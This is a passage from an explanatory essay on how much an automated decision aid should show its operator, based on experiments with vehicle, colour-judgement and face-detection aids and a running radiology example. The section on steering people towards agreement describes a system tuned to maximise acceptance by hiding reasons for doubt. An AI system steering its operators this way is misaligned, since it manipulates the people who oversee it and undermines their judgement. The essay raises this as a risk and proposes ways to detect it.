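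The system should usually add information faster than it removes it, because a false alarm does the cataloguer less harm than a missed drop in accuracy. The software could restore the display after one bad day but wait for a good month before proposing to remove it again.

The system could also add information without asking the operator and seek her consent only for removing it. Vogl and colleagues point out that each request for consent takes attention, and small decisions add up in a busy job. If the system removes information only after a long period of good results, it will rarely need to ask.

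The operator could also set limits on how little or how much the system shows. A radiologist might require the aid to show its confidence at all times and to keep long explanations off the screen during emergencies. But an upper limit would bring back the main danger of operator control, since a radiologist who overtrusts the aid could set the limit too low. The aid should therefore show warnings about unfamiliar images or falling accuracy whatever the limit.

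### Steering people towards agreement

An automatic display could also manipulate the operator. Suppose the scan aid's supplier judges its product by how often radiologists accept its answers. The supplier could use a model like Purdue's to find the display that most often produces agreement, even if that display hides reasons to doubt them.

The search game shows how this could happen. When the robot recommended light armour and its previous recommendation had been right, low transparency was the best way to keep people's trust high. But people could lose 20 seconds in this situation if they trusted the robot when it was wrong. A system designed to maintain trust would have withheld the thermal images from people who had good reason to look at them.

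Rewarding correct decisions instead of trust removes much of this danger, but somebody still has to decide how much extra time better accuracy justifies. With equal weights, the Purdue policy never showed the thermal images. A hospital manager who wanted scans read faster could choose similar weights, and the radiologist might never learn that a fuller display existed. She should know what the system is set to optimize and be able to open the full display herself. Because she is responsible for the diagnosis, she or her department should also help choose the weights.

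The hospital could check for steering by occasionally adding old scans with confirmed diagnoses to the radiologist's work, including some that the aid gets wrong. The automatic display is helping her judge if it makes her accept more of the aid's correct answers and reject more of its wrong ones. If she accepts more of both, it is only making the aid more persuasive.

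## Whether more information still helps when the system is rarely wrong

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments that measure how often people accept an aid's right advice and reject its wrong advice. In one, Gegoff and colleagues varied both how much the aid showed and how often it was right. Designers who favour showing less would expect the extra information to become less useful as the aid improves. Those who want a high minimum amount of information would expect it to matter most when the aid is rarely wrong, because people have stopped looking for errors.

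### A better aid and a worse one

The 193 participants, mostly novices in their early twenties, each completed 120 missions. The task was much like Tatasciore and colleagues' task, in which an aid recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles based on speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Events such as thunderstorms could change a vehicle's scores.

At medium transparency, the screen showed the aid's final scores as bars and marked which vehicle was better on each measure. High transparency also showed a symbol for every event the aid had included and the number it had added or subtracted for that event. If the aid had left out a thunderstorm, an operator could see that its symbol was missing. An operator with the medium display had to redo the calculation to find the same mistake.

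About half the participants at each transparency level worked with an aid that was 65% reliable, and the rest with one that was 90% reliable. They did not know these percentages, but the instructions described the first aid as only reasonably reliable and the second as highly reliable. Participants received feedback after every mission. They also had to judge whether the aid's figures were accurate, because it could make a small mistake and still recommend the better vehicle.

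| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances, both aids | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Time per correct decision, both aids | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload rating out of 100, both aids | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Correct rejections, 90% aid only | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The gain in correct acceptances came mainly from people with the less reliable aid. At medium transparency, they did clearly worse than people with the more reliable aid, but at high transparency the two groups were about equal. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller display removed the disuse associated with low reliability.

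Some of the improvement in correct acceptances may be in spotting bad figures. To score a correct acceptance, participants had to choose the recommended vehicle and also judge the aid's figures correctly. Someone who rightly took the advice but missed a small arithmetic error therefore counted as a failure, even though they had not rejected it.

The fuller display did not help people catch the 90% aid's mistakes. They accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations at either transparency level. At high transparency, people rejected a smaller share of wrong recommendations from the 90% aid (0.65) than from the 65% aid (0.76).

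This last difference is less certain than the others. It comes from a planned comparison with a p-value of 0.02, which appears to be one-sided. Reliability had no significant effect on rejections at medium transparency, but its effect did not differ significantly between the two transparency levels either. The 90% aid also made errors on only 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those errors led to a wrong recommendation, so each person's rejection rate depends on a handful of decisions.

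Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had varied both reliability and transparency. In one, people supervised a simulated swarm of vehicles that was 70% or 90% reliable. Higher reliability led to more misuse and more acceptance without checking. Transparency made people more accurate, and this benefit did not depend on reliability.

The other appears to be the experiment in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), where people monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. As Gegoff and colleagues summarise it, the robot was right 67% or 100% of the time, and the only effect was greater trust in the more reliable robot. According to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people lost confidence in the robot after a mistake even when it showed its reasoning.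 A robot that is never wrong gives its operator no errors to catch, so this comparison provides little evidence about rare errors.

### Why wrong advice got through

The result at 90% reliability has two obvious explanations, which support different designs. People may no longer have needed the extra information, in which case a designer could remove it, or they may have needed it but stopped reading it.

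The first explanation is more plausible than the rejection rates suggest. Suppose one aid gives wrong advice on 350 of 1,000 decisions and another on 100. An operator who accepts 24% of the first aid's errors accepts 84, while one who accepts 35% of the second aid's errors accepts 35. The second operator catches a smaller share of the errors but makes fewer mistakes overall. Theories of supervisory monitoring, which hold that people direct their attention where they expect it to be useful, predict that she will look less often at a display that rarely reveals a problem.

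Still, people with the high display accepted 35% of the better aid's wrong recommendations, although the evidence they needed to reject them was on the screen. People with the worse aid had the same display and caught more of its errors, so the task did not make errors impossible to find.

Gegoff and colleagues therefore favour the second explanation. Correct decisions took an average of 14.3 seconds with the better aid and 17.2 with the worse one, and they were fastest when the better aid had the fuller display. This fits with people reading less. But the researchers did not track eye movements, and they acknowledge that people may have looked at the information without understanding it. The timings also leave out incorrect decisions, so we cannot tell from them how long people looked at wrong advice before accepting it.

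#### How a careful reader could accept more errors

A third explanation is that people read the display just as carefully but needed stronger evidence to overrule a more accurate aid. A simple model shows how much difference this could make.

Suppose that checking the display gives the operator a score for how good the advice looks. The score averages +1 when the advice is right and −1 when it is wrong, and it varies around each average with a standard deviation of 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, she makes the fewest mistakes by accepting advice that scores above

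s = −½ ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the aid's reliability. At 65% the threshold is about −0.3, and she rejects roughly three-quarters of the wrong advice. At 90% it drops to −1.1, and she rejects just under half. She reads equally well in both cases, but at 90% a slightly worrying score is more likely to come from right advice that looks bad than from wrong advice.

By this standard, the participants with the better aid were cautious. But the standard changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as bad as rejecting right advice, the threshold at 90% reliability goes back up to zero, and the operator should reject 84% of the wrong advice. A radiologist who lets her threshold fall as the aid improves might make the fewest mistakes overall but miss too many tumours.

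A later experiment gives this explanation some support. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw a label on each recommendation that described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%.

These students rejected 64% of the aid's wrong recommendations when it was highly confident and 74% when it was somewhat confident, close to the 65% and 76% in the earlier experiment. However, their *sensitivity*, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong regardless of how willing they are to accept it, did not differ significantly between highly confident advice (1.80) and somewhat confident advice (1.87).

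If the students had stopped reading when the aid was confident, their sensitivity should have fallen. It seems more likely that they still used the evidence but were more willing to trust the aid when unsure. This is only indirect evidence about the 90% aid, because a label that changes from one mission to the next may not affect people the same way as a long run of good advice.

The explanations call for different remedies. An operator who no longer reads the display needs a reason to look at it, such as occasional test cases with known errors. If she reads it but sets her threshold for accepting the system's advice too low, she needs to know how much harm a missed error would do. Removing the information would harm her, because she still uses it to tell good advice from bad.

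### Reasons helped, but confidence labels did not

The same experiment compared the value of reasons and confidence information. Each student used a low-transparency display for half the missions and a high-transparency display, which also showed the aid's calculations, for the other half.

Among students who saw no confidence labels, the high display raised correct acceptances from 0.85 to 0.91 and sensitivity from 1.79 to 2.18. Correct rejections rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. Students who saw the labels improved similarly. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

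People could use the calculations to find out which recommendations were wrong. If the symbol for a thunderstorm was missing, for example, they could see what the aid had overlooked and work out whether it mattered. A label showed only how likely the aid was to be right. People accepted more advice, both good and bad, when that likelihood was high and less when it was low, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

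The advice was also right too often for the confidence label alone to change the best decision. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so a person with no other information should have accepted it. The researchers contrast this with McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Doing the opposite of that advice would have improved the pilots' decisions, and confidence information did make them less prone to automation bias.

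The labels might still have prompted the students to check the calculations, but the students showed no sign of using them this way. Reasons helped about as much when the aid was highly confident as when it was only somewhat confident. This is a problem for a display that automatically shows more when confidence is low, because it relies on the operator making good use of the extra information then. But the students had no other task competing for their attention, and a radiologist with 50 scans to read might have more use for a cue about where to look.

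Specific information about uncertainty may also work better than a single label. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the uncertainty was about particular conditions that affected the plan. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that such information can increase correct acceptances. A warning that fog might slow one vehicle gives an operator something to check. In the hospital, "poor image quality in the lower left lung" might help more than "60% confident".

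A separate research group obtained a similar result with ships. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 72 students used an aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions, and the aid gave the right direction on 87.5% of the turns. Before they started, the students learned which factors the aid used: the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and the rules for passing. They followed its advice more, and steered more safely, than people in an earlier study. In the second experiment, showing confidence estimates beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

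The comparison with the earlier study cannot isolate the effect of the explanation, because Pharmer and colleagues had also changed the aid to account for the passing rules. Sailors who had just learned those rules may have followed the aid more because its advice made more sense to them. But if the explanation did help, it did so without taking up screen space during the task, which supports moving some information into briefings.

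Telling people more about their own trust may not be a good substitute for giving them the system's reasons either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), another experiment from Western Australia, higher transparency again made people faster and more accurate, but feedback meant to calibrate their trust added nothing.

### More agreement and no better rejection

To see whether these effects held across studies, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments with the vehicle task, including the two from their research on operator choice. Each experiment compared a fixed low level of transparency with a fixed high one. They gave more weight to experiments with more precise results.

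With high transparency, people used the aid more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. They also trusted the aid more and were more inclined to agree with it. Their accuracy improved only because they accepted more of its right advice, as they did not reject more of its wrong advice.

The two newest experiments showed no significant gain in overall sensitivity when analysed separately. Including them makes the pooled result more credible than if it covered only successful experiments, but all six experiments used the same task and came from one laboratory.

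Results have sometimes been better in other tasks. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of 17 experiments published up to January 2021. In six of them, people responded to an agent's proposals, and in three of those six, transparency improved both the acceptance of right proposals and the rejection of wrong ones. Nobody has explained why transparency mostly improved only acceptance in the later vehicle experiments, so it is too early to conclude that showing reasons on a screen cannot help people catch errors.

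If the pooled result applies more widely, it changes what a display is worth. In the vehicle experiments, *d* (the share of errors that the information helps an operator catch) was close to zero. The main benefit was less disuse, which the formula for a display's value leaves out.

Improving the system affects this benefit in two opposing ways. There are more correct answers to reject by mistake, so extra information can prevent more of these rejections. If a display led the radiologist to accept five more of every hundred correct answers, it would prevent 49 mistaken rejections per thousand scans at 98% reliability and 40 at 80%. But operators also reject fewer correct answers when they know that a system is good. This second effect was stronger in the experiment with the 65% and 90% aids, where the extra information did much less to improve acceptance with the better aid. On accuracy alone,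 the experiment supports the claim that extra information loses value as reliability rises.

### Whether the information costs attention

In the same experiment, people with the fuller display decided 4.5 seconds faster and found the work easier, and the time saved did not depend significantly on which aid they had. This is evidence against the other argument for showing less, that information takes attention.

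More information can save time if it replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do. With the medium display, people who wanted to check the aid's scores had to add up the effects of the weather themselves. The high display showed this sum in symbols and numbers next to the bars. Gegoff and colleagues think this is why their results were better than those of earlier studies, many of which had explained the advice in text.

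Part of the 4.5-second saving probably comes from the unusual requirement to judge the aid's figures on every mission. In the experiment with confidence labels, people only had to accept or reject the advice, and the fuller display still saved about one second.

These comparisons are between a fuller display and a sparser one, but *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) also included a group who saw no extra information. Their correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds for people with a high level of information and 19.9 seconds for those with a medium level. The two groups with information also had to judge its accuracy, which may explain some of the difference.

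An extra 1.5 seconds is close to the two seconds assumed for the cataloguer and, with her other figures unchanged, would move the break-even point from 96% reliability to 97%. But the medium display took 5.7 seconds longer than no information, which would put the break-even point at about 89%. A badly chosen middle level can therefore require more attention than either extreme, and a designer who gradually strips down a full display could make it slower to use before making it faster.

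The systematic review also found little sign of overload. Only two of its 17 experiments reported higher mental workload with more transparency. In one, people looked at the display longer, and in the other they had more text to read.

However, the vehicle task gave people nothing else to watch. In real work, a display may do the most harm by distracting the operator from other things. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) with licensed nuclear control room operators. When information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster and reported less workload. When they supervised automation that ran the whole plant and separate screens showed what it was doing, they became worse at detecting problems in the plant. They reported no extra workload, so a workload questionnaire would not have revealed this decline.

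van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. A radiologist could face the same difficulty if the aid's reasons appeared on a second monitor. A coloured patch on the scan itself would at least keep her eyes on the image.

The effect of showing more information also varies between people. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that more transparency made people with good control of their attention more accurate, but did not help those with poorer control. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when many people get no benefit from the display. This is some reason to let operators choose how much they see, provided they can tell which group they are in.

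There is also some evidence for giving less information at first. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* compared a driving assistant that gave a little information and more on request with one that gave everything at once. Drivers found the on-demand version more natural, and when the assistant was highly reliable, they were more likely to comply with that version's requests to take over the car. Higher compliance doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement, though, since a driver who obeys every request will also obey mistaken ones.

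### Keeping the information and removing the advice

If explained advice makes people more inclined to agree, a designer could keep the information but leave out the recommendation. A radiologist, for example, would see a measurement of each shadow and how it had changed since the last scan. She would have to reach her own conclusion, which might make her examine the information more closely.

Gegoff and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 experiment with 142 participants, who each did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The aid recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time, and its calculations contained the same kinds of errors in both sets of missions.

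People were slightly better at judging the accuracy of the aid's information when it made no recommendation (94% compared with 93%). The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Removing recommendations slowed people down and made them choose the right vehicle less often (85% compared with 89%).

The extra information improved people's choices only when they also had a recommendation, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People given both chose the right vehicle 91% of the time. This pattern is not firmly established, because the test of whether the benefit differed with and without a recommendation was not significant. The safest conclusion is that hiding the recommendation did not make the information more valuable.

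The vehicle task also seems to differ from the hospital in an important way, because participants could do it at least as well as the aid they later had to check. In this experiment, they chose correctly in 86% of practice missions without any help. In the experiment with confidence labels, participants were right on about 83% of practice missions, while the aid was right on only 75%. People this accurate can correct an aid by repeating its work more carefully.

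A scan aid that is 98% reliable may be better at the task than the radiologist who supervises it. If she would be wrong more often than the aid, many of her disagreements with it will be her mistakes. The aid's reasons could help her recognise when it has detected something she missed, but they would also have to reveal the few cases in which she is right and it is wrong. None of the vehicle experiments tested people with an aid so much better than they were.

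### What two hours of practice can show

The vehicle experiments lasted two to two and a half hours, and nearly all participants were novices. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the systematic review also used people without expertise in the task. Studies with pilots, ship navigators and nuclear operators have generally found that transparency improves performance, but the nuclear results show that the benefits can depend on how a job is organised.

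Even within a short session, the extra information became more useful with practice, the opposite of what advocates of showing less would predict. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, high transparency gave people no advantage over low transparency in the first 50 missions. In the last 50, people with the high-transparency display were better at telling right advice from wrong and decided faster. They apparently had to learn how to use the extra information before it could help them.

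A newcomer may need time with a full display before it becomes useful, so a museum that judged the display by the second cataloguer's first morning might remove it too soon. After a year, she may know the software well enough to work without the information, or she may read it so quickly that there is little point in removing it. A two-hour experiment can detect the early learning but not these later changes.

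Gegoff and colleagues also kept reliability fixed for each participant, comparing people who used only a 65% aid with people who used only a 90% aid. The radiologist, however, works with one aid as it improves. After months of correcting a poor system, she might check a good one far more closely than the participants did. Even the 90% aid made an error about every ten missions, roughly five times as often as the scan aid at its best, and participants learned of each error immediately.

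## How people respond when accuracy rises or falls

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have run experiments in which an aid's reliability changed while people were using it. People's trust in the aid often didn't rise and fall with its reliability.

### Trust after a poor start

In the first experiment, 98 people judged whether pictures made of small squares contained more blue or more orange. The split was 51 to 49, and each picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its answer beforehand. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. Participants were told that the aid's accuracy might vary, but they never found out which answers were right. They rated their trust every ten trials.

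Trust fell whether the aid became more or less accurate. People whose aid got worse trusted it highly at first, but their trust dropped after a delay. People whose aid improved trusted it less and less, even though it made no errors in the last block.

An aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which the aid started at 70% accuracy. For the 49 new participants, it reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that people should start using an improving system only once it is reasonably reliable. They suggested a threshold of about 70%, the level below which Wickens and Dixon (2007) had found aids stop being useful.

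A lasting bad first impression is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit all of the results. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people with the 50% aid trusted theirs, and the 70% group's trust fell further during that block. The 70% group was also in a separate, later experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People trusted the aid more as it improved, but they still did not make full use of it. Those whose aid started at 70% accuracy got only 80% to 85% of their answers right throughout, even in the three blocks when the aid was perfect. Every mistake they made in those blocks was disuse, meaning that they rejected a correct answer from the aid.

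The scan aid starts at 80% accuracy, above the suggested threshold. But the participants could barely see the right answer on their own, so even a mediocre aid was useful to them. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time might find an 80% aid a nuisance and form a lasting dislike of it.

### Relying on a system without trusting it more

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the colour task, but this time people answered before seeing the aid's answer and could then switch to it. The researchers recruited 139 people online and analysed the results of 80, after removing those who did little better than chance on their own.

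Trust stayed about level in both groups. But when people disagreed with the aid, those with the improving aid switched to its answer slightly more often as the session went on, and those with the worsening aid switched slightly less often. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

People's final answers also became more accurate as the aid improved and less accurate as it got worse. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because people's accuracy can change with the aid's even if they don't notice that the aid has changed. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time unaided and switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, however good the aid is. Their final accuracy would be about 58% with a 50% accurate aid and 83% with a perfect one.

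Without feedback, people would find it hard to notice the improvement, because they could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. If a person who is right on 65% of trials makes mistakes independently of the aid, the two agree on 50% of trials when the aid is guessing and on 65% when it is perfect. The person would still disagree with a perfect aid on about a third of trials, and might blame the aid.

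In a further experiment, reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the right answer after every trial, but trust again stayed level as reliability changed. People whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout than people whose aid started at 50% reliability, even after the two aids had swapped reliability levels. Holland and Neyedli suspect that people formed an early opinion and then paid less attention to how well the aid performed.

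Trust fell in one of these experiments, rose in another and stayed level in two. The experiments also show that a trust rating can be a poor guide to what people do with a system's advice. Even when average trust stays level, people may react differently, with some leaving the slider where it was and others revising their opinion. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) proposes a way to separate such inertia from learning when people report what they expect of an AI system.

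#### Why long experience can slow the reaction

The colour task took a single session, but the radiologist has used the aid for a year before the scanner changes, which may make her slower to react. Yu, Conway and colleagues found that trust changes more slowly as people become familiar with a system, and that failures affect trust more than successes do. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes both as general properties of trust, along with a third, that trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before.

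A strong reaction to failures would help the radiologist after the scanner changes, as long as she noticed the aid's errors, but her long experience with the aid would slow her response. Suppose she could learn the truth about every scan immediately, and the aid had been right on 98% of the 12,000 scans she read last year. After a month of 1,000 scans at 90%, its overall record would still be 97.4%. If she judged the aid by that record, her opinion would hardly change. If she counted only the last 200 scans, she would see the full drop within four working days, but her opinion would also shift with every run of good or bad luck.

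A late error may damage trust as much as an early one. *How Can I Trust You?* compared people's trust before and after an automation failure that came either early or late in a drive. Trust fell by about 31% after the early failure and 35% after the late one, not a significant difference. However, a single obvious failure is much easier to notice than a gradual increase in plausible mistakes.

### People who correct a system

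Unlike the radiologist, who teaches her system, the participants in the colour task could not change the aid. Correcting a system may affect what people think of it.

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to check a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. The system was simulated, using answers the researchers had prepared by hand. One group corrected mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed the system learned from these corrections between rounds. The other group only said whether each answer was right.

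Over three rounds of 30 photographs each, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total. People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate than people who didn't, whichever way its accuracy had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that mistakes were more memorable for people who had to correct them.

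Participants noticed the direction of change, and those who saw accuracy rise reported more improvement than those who saw it stay level or fall. But trust at the end did not differ significantly between the groups. This may be reasonable, since everyone had seen the same number of mistakes overall. The result also suggests that asking people how accurate a system is now may reveal more than asking whether they trust it.

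#### A weaker result in the follow-up

The 2020 experiment could not separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, varied the two independently, with accuracy fixed at 80%. They analysed data from 107 people, including some from the 2020 experiment.

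This time, making corrections had no statistically significant effect on people's estimates of accuracy or their trust, although the paper's abstract says that it lowered both. People who made corrections were more likely to think the system had become worse. Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference.

Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants rewrote this list, some only corrected the subject and rated the words, and others gave no feedback that they thought would change the program. The three groups did not differ significantly in their trust or their estimates of the program's accuracy. All three thought the program improved from round to round, although it was 80% accurate throughout. In the face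 experiment, people had thought a system with equally steady accuracy got worse.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of feedback. Whether a face is in the box is a matter of fact, so a correction repairs an obvious mistake. Which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may seem more like teaching the program to think as you do. But the experiments also differed in transparency, because the program showed its reasons to everyone who read the passages and to nobody who checked the photographs. Those readers may have thought the program was improving because they were getting used to its reasons.

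Many of the radiologist's corrections resemble those in the face experiment, because a tumour is either there or it isn't. She might therefore remember the mistakes she has corrected and underrate the aid. A record that includes the scans the aid got right could counter this.

#### Assuming that feedback helped

People can also be too optimistic about what their corrections achieve. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied people who taught a software agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and marked where it should have acted differently. The system then chose the ready-made replacement that best matched the participant's corrections so far. Participants knew that the replacement could be worse than the old agent.

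One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. The agents ran on the same grid as before, a random grid, or the grid where their scores differed most. Comparing them on this last grid best helped people tell whether the update had improved the agent, especially when it had made the agent worse. It also reduced people's tendency to assume that feedback always improves a system.

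This optimism need not conflict with the results of the face experiment. A radiologist could underrate the aid's overall accuracy and still assume that last night's training improved it. She would need a record of its accuracy to correct the first mistake and a comparison with the previous version to correct the second.

If the hospital sends the operator a monthly summary of scans on which the diagnostic aid's answer has changed, it should choose scans with confirmed diagnoses so that she can tell whether the aid has improved. The summary should also include results for a large set of ordinary scans, because a version that does better on three dramatic examples could still be worse overall.

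### When a more accurate version makes the team less accurate

An update can cause trouble even when it makes the system more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its predictions for those patients.

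In one experiment, people played an online game in which they and an AI called Marvin inspected objects for defects. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a perfect answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square.

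#### An example with 100 objects

Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and Marvin is wrong about all of them. A player who has learned this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the 15 remaining errors are all on blue squares, the player can carry on as before and still earn $3.20.

Now suppose the new version is right about every blue square but wrong about 15 red circles. A player who hasn't noticed the change still avoids the blue squares and accepts the other 80 answers, of which 65 are right and 15 are wrong.

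| | Marvin's accuracy | Player's earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | $3.20 |
| Mistakes only on some of the blue squares, player carries on as before | 85% | $3.20 |
| Mistakes on red circles, player carries on as before | 85% | $0.20 |
| Either update, once the player has learned the new pattern | 85% | $3.40 |

The second update therefore harms the player only while she is learning the new pattern, but her losses in that period can exceed her later gains. If she took 100 objects to notice the pattern, she would lose $3.00 and then gain 20 cents per 100 objects, so she would need another 1,500 objects to break even.

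This is an extreme example, but the experiment had a similar result. Players inspected 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Their scores improved when the update introduced no new kinds of mistakes, but when it did, they scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate version. Players had only 75 objects left after the update, so the experiment does not show whether the version with new kinds of mistakes would eventually have led to higher scores than the old one.

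#### Measuring and improving compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the update with mistakes on red circles scores 65/80, or 0.81, and the other scores 1. The researchers also trained real models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. A hospital's aid would normally start with far more than 200 examples, so its updates might be less disruptive.

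Developers can train a new version to avoid new mistakes. Training normally minimises a *loss*, L, which is a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, D, which equals L for each example that the old version got right and zero for the rest:

L(total) = L + λD

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 2, poor answers on cases the old version got right count three times as much as other poor answers. In the researchers' tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a much larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the penalty to each user. This could help a chest specialist and a spine specialist who rely on the same aid for different things, although the improvement varied widely among users in its tests.

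Even well-trained operators need to be told when the system changes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for users' difficulty in understanding how an update has changed a system's reasoning. It argues that this problem is worst for people who know the old version and are confident in it. If the system starts to give different answers, they may not be able to tell whether it has improved or got worse, and may take longer to adjust.

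This complicates the idea that familiar operators need less information. After an update, the experienced radiologist may confidently check the wrong scans out of habit, whereas her colleague who joined in the second year has no old habits to unlearn. The experienced radiologist may therefore need more information about the change, even though she needs less help with the basics of using the aid.

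The new scanner can cause similar trouble even if the aid isn't updated. Suppose the aid used to make most of its mistakes on images from the portable machine, so the radiologist learned to check those carefully. With the new scanner, it could make most of its mistakes on ordinary chest scans. Penalizing a new version for departing from the old version's answers would not help, because the old version is unreliable on the new scanner's images.

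### One display at three stages

A fixed display has to work for the radiologist while the aid is learning, when it is at its best, and after the scanner changes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she reads 50 scans a day, spends ten seconds studying the reasons for each answer, and catches half of the aid's errors by doing so.

| | First weeks | After a year | With the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
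| Reliability | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong answers per day | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Errors caught per day because of the reasons | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Reading time per error caught | 100 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 200 seconds |

A sparse display would save her about eight minutes a day. That is attractive after a year, but in the first weeks she would miss five errors a day that she could have caught, and she would have little chance to learn which mistakes the aid tends to make. With the new scanner, she would miss two or three errors a day, and the screen would look the same as it did when the aid was at its best.

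A full display works well in the first weeks and could be valuable again with the new scanner. After a year, she spends nearly 17 minutes reading for every error she catches. A hospital might accept this to catch missed tumours, but not to catch false flags that a colleague would soon correct. The greater danger is that she stops reading the reasons. If she studies them for only one scan in ten by the time the new scanner arrives, she will catch one extra error every four days, when she could have caught ten in that time.

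Showing only the aid's confidence would be a compromise, but it would not explain the aid's mistakes to a beginner. With the new scanner, the confidence figures might also be as misleading as the answers.

A fixed level of detail fails more at some stages than at others, and a full display may still be the best fixed choice when errors are severe. But a display designed only to explain individual answers, whether sparse or full, does not tell the operator whether the system as a whole is getting better or worse, which she needs to know at all three stages.

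### Showing how the system is learning

The designers who favour showing less as a system improves also recommend a separate kind of transparency for learning systems: telling operators that the system learns, what input it needs, how it has performed, how fast it is likely to improve and how good it can become. They did not test these recommendations, but the experiments on changing accuracy help to show which could be most useful.

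The system should make clear that it learns, either during operator training or when someone first uses it. A general statement may have little effect on trust, since it made no difference in the 2026 face experiment, but it could still affect what operators do. For example, a radiologist who doesn't know that the aid learns has no reason to correct its answer after she has written her own report.

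The designers give the example of a recommendation service that learns only from product ratings. A customer who doesn't know this may never rate anything, so the recommendations won't improve. The radiologist should likewise know whether the aid learns from the answers she accepts, because she might accept a doubtful flag just to move on to the next scan. The aid could let her mark such cases as "not sure" to keep them out of the training data.

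Teaching the system should not become a burden, however. The designers cite research in which people became frustrated when a system repeatedly asked them whether it was right. A system can instead learn from people's ordinary work, but they still need to know which of their actions it learns from.

The designers suggest giving users easy access to the system's past performance, particularly when developers cannot predict how it will improve. A monthly record would reveal the effect of the new scanner sooner than an annual average, which would hide it much as the radiologist's long experience does.

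If the hospital confirms 50 diagnoses a month, the display could report "49 of 50 right in May, 45 of 50 in June" and mark the date when the scanner changed. The raw counts would show the operator how little evidence there is. The record should also separate false flags from missed tumours and mark each update, so she can see whether a new version makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other.

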